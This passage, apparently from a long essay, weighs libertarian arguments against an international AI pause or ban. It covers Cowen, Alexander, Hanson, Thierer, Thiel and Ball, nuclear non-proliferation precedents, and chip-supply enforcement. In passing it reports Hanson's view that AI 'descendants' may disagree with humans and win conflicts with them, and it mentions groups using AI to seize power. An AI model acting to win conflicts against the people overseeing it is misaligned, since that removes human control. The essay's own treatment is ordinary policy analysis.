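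Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten, accusing Cowen of arguing that because we have no idea what will happen, everything will be fine. If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, Alexander argued, we would have no idea what its crew wanted, but that would be no reason to relax. He couldn't tell exactly what Cowen was arguing, so he considered three versions of the argument.

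The first argument is that inventions have almost never threatened humanity, so we should assume that AI won't either. Alexander replies that the estimate depends on which past cases we choose. None of the perhaps one hundred major inventions since farming began has wiped out humanity. But about a dozen times, an early human species gave rise to a more intelligent one, and by his account the newcomers wiped out their predecessors every time. Laplace's standard rule for estimating chances from few cases adds one to the number of disasters and two to the number of cases. It gives a chance of extinction of 1/102, or about 1 per cent, for inventions and 13/14, or about 93 per cent, for successor species. The second figure is unreliable because the fossil record is too thin to show that each successor wiped out its predecessor. The first is also unreliable, because nobody would be here to count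 the cases if an earlier invention had killed everyone.

In the second version, extinction must be unlikely because it is only one of a great many possible outcomes. With 100 outcomes, its share would be 1 per cent. But the share depends on how we divide the outcomes. If we listed 20 ways AI could kill everyone alongside the 99 other outcomes, extinction would make up 20 of 119, or about 17 per cent.

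In the last version, a danger nobody can prove should count as zero. Alexander recalls that people dismissed human transmission of the new coronavirus this way because nobody had yet studied it. His own estimate was a 33 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction, and he asked Cowen for a number. He added that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50 per cent probability. That can't be right in general, because "AI kills everyone", "AI makes everyone rich" and "AI changes little" can't each have a 50 per cent chance.

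*0. Introduction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends Cowen and says that he and his critics disagree about method. If history is as complicated as historians find it, people may be much worse at forecasting social change than they think. That is a good reason to distrust a figure such as 33 per cent, but not to act as if the figure were close to zero.

The word "distant" also leaves out how much is at stake. Suppose, as a rough example, that advanced AI will prevent 10 million deaths a year, so a six-month pause would result in 5 million more deaths. In a world of eight billion people, the pause would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.06 percentage points. For someone who puts that chance at 1 per cent, the pause would have to remove about a sixteenth of the danger, while for Alexander it would have to remove only about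 one part in 500. Cowen could answer that nobody knows whether six months would remove any of the danger, or whether China would use the time to catch up. This is a better argument than agnosticism, but it also relies on predictions.

Agnosticism is also an awkward position for an opponent of central control. In a May 2023 EconTalk interview, *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Cowen said people worried about AI were too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state to avert an uncertain risk. But if nobody can foresee the results of AI, nobody can foresee the results of a treaty either, and the lasting tyranny it might bring is also a distant possibility.

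### Hanson against Tallinn

Reason, a libertarian magazine, invited Hanson to debate the pause letter with Jaan Tallinn, a technology investor who had helped write Skype's software and co-founded the Future of Life Institute. The debate appeared on 12 May 2023, according to *Press/Media on Robin Hanson*, which lists more than a dozen other conversations about AI Hanson had that spring.

Tallinn thought people in the AI companies already agreed on the need for caution. He told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, in *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, that the companies held reasonable discussions about coordinating with one another but never said when they would do it, which a pause with a set date would settle.

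Reason's *Jaan Tallinn and Robin Hanson* reports that Hanson considered the worry about AI to be mostly a general "future fear". He thinks most people have always feared change, and would have voted against most past changes if they had understood what was coming. Fifty years ago the public could picture a nuclear-powered future unusually clearly, and in effect voted against it. Hanson also thought the disaster Yudkowsky feared was very unlikely. According to Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanson put the chance that a sudden leap in AI would end the world at less than 1 per cent. His plan for punishing near misses was the most he would offer people who disagreed.

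Nuclear energy is a good example of a loss that people hardly notice. In *Pause For Thought*, Astral Codex Ten's survey of the pause debate, Alexander describes how advocates of regulation use the same history to argue that regulators usually prevent bad outcomes, even if they prevent good ones too. He writes that America has had no major nuclear accident since its Nuclear Regulatory Commission began work in 1975, though only because the commission stopped anyone from building a plant until 2023. He exaggerates on both points, since a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, and dozens of reactors already planned by 1975 opened later. Someone who fears extinction would still gladly accept a regulator with that record, but Hanson would not.

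Hanson had not changed his mind by 2026. In a post on Overcoming Bias that year, he wrote that big changes usually turn out well, even though each one probably risks huge losses, so anyone who wants to block one should have concrete reasons to expect it to be worse than the others. He now believes that too many big cultural changes are harming the world, but he sees little prospect of slowing change overall and little point in blocking a few changes at random. He regards AI systems as our descendants because their makers train them on human behaviour, and he thinks we should expect them to differ from us, disagree with us and win conflicts with us, as we would expect of our children.

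One reader objected that we don't let children drive until they are mature enough to do so safely. Another said that closely related species have often driven one another to extinction. Hanson replied that "often" is not enough to expect extinction, because expecting an event means giving it a chance of more than 50 per cent. That definition is reasonable, but people take precautions against much smaller chances, and a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify a great deal of caution.

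Another reader of Overcoming Bias saw a problem with Hanson's evidence. People can see the harm of blocking nuclear power in one country because others, such as France, went ahead, but a worldwide AI pause would leave no country outside it for comparison. Like Caplan's point about drug approvals, this supports the fear of a mistaken worldwide ban. But it also limits what the track record can prove, because people survived past mistakes partly by making them in one place at a time.

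### Thierer on a global regulator

Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues in the study *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023) that a worldwide AI regulator would be unwise and would probably fail. He considers calls for bans and pauses largely futile because no major power will limit its own AI while its adversaries may be developing theirs, openly or in secret.

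He thinks treaties, sanctions and accords can help with some malicious uses of AI, as they have with nuclear and chemical weapons, and he recommends continuous communication and cooperation among countries, developers and professional bodies. He is therefore closer to Amodei than the titles of his essays suggest, although he wrote three years earlier and opposed a pause.

Thierer used stronger language in a September 2023 post on the Technology Liberation Front. He warned that some policymakers were about to replace the hypothetical danger of powerful AI with the "very real" existential risk of authoritarian government control of computing and science. He was referring to proposals to license and monitor the most powerful computers. His description is one-sided, because in 2023 a world government in control of computing was as hypothetical as superintelligent AI. National governments have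 a long record of abusing their powers, but few of those abuses threatened humanity's whole future.

His two objections also weaken each other. A treaty that no major power will join can't produce a world tyranny. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the powers agree to a strong treaty, and a 10 per cent chance that such a treaty ends in tyranny. Proposing the treaty then adds only half a percentage point of risk. If the powers became ten times as likely to agree, the added risk would rise to 5 points, but Thierer could no longer call the proposal futile. He could still say that a failed attempt would do harm at home, since a country might introduce licences and surveillance to prepare for a treaty that is never agreed.

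### Thiel and the one-world state

Thiel made his fortune in technology companies and is neither an economist nor a policy analyst. He makes the libertarian argument in religious terms. In a 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, which The New World quotes, he said that anyone who talks about existential risks should also talk about the risk of a "one-world totalitarian state". He thinks people propose world government by default whenever they discuss such dangers. In his account, the Antichrist, the false saviour of Christian prophecy, would take power by talking constantly about Armageddon and promising to prevent it.

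Thiel uses the Antichrist partly as a type of ruler, someone who wants to dominate the world and create a single state. He told the Hoover Institution that Nero and perhaps Napoleon were forerunners. He expanded the argument in a July 2026 essay with Sam Wolfe. They draw on the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov and Pope Benedict XVI to describe the Antichrist as a kindly administrator who speaks of safety, ethics and global coordination. Fortune (2026) takes the theology seriously but objects that this description fits everyone who wants to regulate Thiel.

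Thiel's financial interest doesn't make him wrong. Caplan, who had no such interest, argued in 2008 that exaggerated fears of doom could become the reason for uniting the world. But Thiel's account gives no way to distinguish an honest warning from a dishonest one, since someone who wanted to rule the world might well warn of disaster, and so would someone who had found a real danger. In his sympathetic *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, Lonsdale notes that the risk could be AI, climate change, pandemics or nuclear weapons. An argument that works equally well against every warning would also have worked against the scientists who warned about nuclear war, and most people are glad governments listened to them.

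Thiel's historical claim is also too strong. Some thinkers did call for a world state in response to nuclear weapons, including Niebuhr and Morgenthau around 1960. But eighty years of fear have produced deterrence, alliances, a hotline between Washington and Moscow, and a series of treaties, but no world state. The proposals of 2026 mostly follow the same pattern, since they call for an agreement between two powers or controls on one kind of computer chip.

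He is right that some advocates hope for more. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) sets out a path from voluntary promises by AI companies to binding rules and an international enforcement body. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supports the employees' letter, concedes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that acting on it would give some group of people a way to steer part of humanity's future. He thinks the reasons to worry about this are reasons to design the arrangement well.

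### Ball on a ban

Ball is a policy analyst who held a fellowship at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Dean Ball*. He later worked in the White House. In November 2025 he debated the physicist Max Tegmark, another co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, on Doom Debates' *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* (2025). Tegmark defended, and Ball opposed, a ban on superintelligence that would last until scientists agreed it could be built safely and controllably and the public strongly supported it.

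Ball did so even though he thinks some form of superintelligence will very likely arrive within 20 years and takes the use of AI in biological weapons research seriously, according to Wiblin's summary of a long interview with him. He also worries about the power of AI companies that might one day be worth $50 trillion each. But he thinks a democratic government is supposed to react to the people's impulses. He also doubts that humanity controls technology now, and told 80,000 Hours, half-jokingly, that it may have lost control 50,000 years ago.

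A government that waits for evidence will make fewer unnecessary rules and is less likely to give an agency broad powers against a danger that never comes. But if the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling every 4.2 months, a government that takes two years to pass a law will be dealing with systems that can complete tasks about 50 times as long as when it started. Waiting also fails if the disaster kills everyone, because no government would be left to respond.

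Events in 2026 give Ball some support on speed. In June the US government stopped the rollout of Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, without any treaty. Liron Shapira, who had hosted the debate with Tegmark, thought the official reason was foolish but was still pleased. In *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*, he calls the decision a precedent showing that a government can pause AI. The decision also shows why such powers worry libertarians, because a government that can stop a model for a bad reason can do the same to a company or a critic it dislikes.

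The ban that Tegmark defended would require scientists to agree on the safety of a kind of system that nobody was allowed to build. They could study weaker systems and work out theories, but some would probably always say the evidence was not enough. The ban might then last as long as Hanson fears the long reflection would.

### The nuclear precedent

The control of nuclear weapons by treaty has shown no sign of growing into the world state that critics of an AI treaty fear. The International Atomic Energy Agency has existed since 1957, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. About 190 countries have accepted binding limits, and inspectors visit their reactors and count their uranium. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors learned that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from them, and in 1997 the agency adopted a stronger agreement that lets them visit more places at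 short notice. The agency's powers grew after a failure, as Somin would expect, but it still has no army and cannot tax or arrest anyone.

*The Perils of Pausing AI*, an August 2026 article in the conservative Free Beacon, uses the same treaty as evidence that an AI treaty would fail. Five countries had nuclear weapons when the treaty was ratified, and four more have acquired them since. The article attributes the small number mostly to American power, because allies such as South Korea and Japan did without bombs while they trusted the United States to defend them. North Korea and Pakistan wanted bombs badly enough to build them anyway.

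This is partly fair, but the count makes the treaty look worse than it was. Historians generally think Israel, one of the four, had a bomb before 1970. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined, so North Korea is the only one of the four that joined the treaty and later tested a weapon. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. American protection and the treaty probably worked together, since an ally could more safely give up the bomb if inspectors were checking its neighbours.

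The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was much easier to accept than an AI pause would be. It let the five strongest nuclear powers keep their weapons, whereas a pause would have to bind the United States and China, the two countries furthest ahead in AI. Those two agreed in November 2024 that decisions about nuclear weapons should not be left to AI, according to The Korea Times, but neither had to give up anything it wanted or admit an inspector. Agreements in which great powers gave up weapons they already had are closer precedents for a pause. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch.

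The world can tolerate a few failures to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, because deterrence still works among nine countries. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, even one failure would be too many with superintelligence. The need to prevent every failure could push a modest treaty towards the powers that libertarians fear. Yudkowsky wrote in Time magazine in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Powerful states could enforce a treaty this way without a world government, but they would have to be prepared to attack weaker states, perhaps on mistaken intelligence, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003.

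### How much control a pause would need

The amount of surveillance needed depends on how many people could break the rules. Suppose each country able to build dangerous AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of doing so in secret. The chance that none does in 20 years is about 2 per cent if 190 countries are able to, and about 90 per cent if only five are.

The United States now has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an article in Mint by members of a research group, argues that governments could use this concentration to enforce a "hardwired pause". Factories would switch from making chips that can train new models to making chips that can only run approved ones. One Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines that print the most advanced chips, and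 each machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Training a model well beyond today's best would take hundreds of thousands of chips running for months or years. If each chip and its cooling used 1.4 kilowatts, 300,000 of them would need about as much electricity as 350,000 American homes, which would be hard to hide.

Inspecting a few factories and large data centres is far less intrusive than Bostrom's plan to put a camera on every person. Inspections also address Thierer's concern that countries would cheat in secret, though not his claim that they would refuse to sign a treaty.

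The plan could become more intrusive with time. The group says a pause might last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. If better methods cut the number of chips needed by two-thirds each year, a project that needs 300,000 chips today would need about 1,200 in five years and only five in ten years. A government would then have to watch small businesses and private homes. If the number fell by only one-third each year, the same project would still need about 5,200 chips after ten years. But keeping progress that slow would probably require the limits on research in Scher's treaty, which would reach into universities and private conversations. The libertarian objection therefore applies much less to a pause of two or three years than to a permanent ban.

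The group also mentions scientific preserves, places under international control where researchers could still use the chips that the rest of the world had given up. Scientists could study stronger systems there, which might solve the problem with Tegmark's ban. But whoever controlled the preserves would have the only means of building the most powerful AI. A treaty could then create a singleton without first growing into a government, if the people in charge used the systems to seize power as Davidson and colleagues describe. Splitting control among rival countries would reduce that danger, though each would have a reason to take what it learned home.

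Whether a treaty is worth the risk of tyranny depends heavily on how dangerous AI is. Caplan gave a single world state a 25 per cent chance of becoming a lasting tyranny. If a treaty had a 4 per cent chance of growing into such a state, it would add one percentage point of risk. Alexander put the chance of extinction at 33 per cent, so even if he thought the tyranny as bad as extinction, he would accept the treaty if it removed more than about a thirtieth of the danger. Someone who also thought them equally bad but put the total danger from AI below 1 per cent, as Hanson did for a sudden leap, would have to refuse even a treaty that worked perfectly.

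A treaty also differs from a world state because its members can leave. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a country withdraw with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and conducted its first nuclear test three years later. A right to leave protects countries if the treaty's authority turns bad, but it also protects a country that wants to build what the treaty forbids. Control of the chip supply might make withdrawal less dangerous for everyone else, because a country that left would lose access to new chips and might need years to make its own. That would give the remaining members time to respond while preserving the right to leave.
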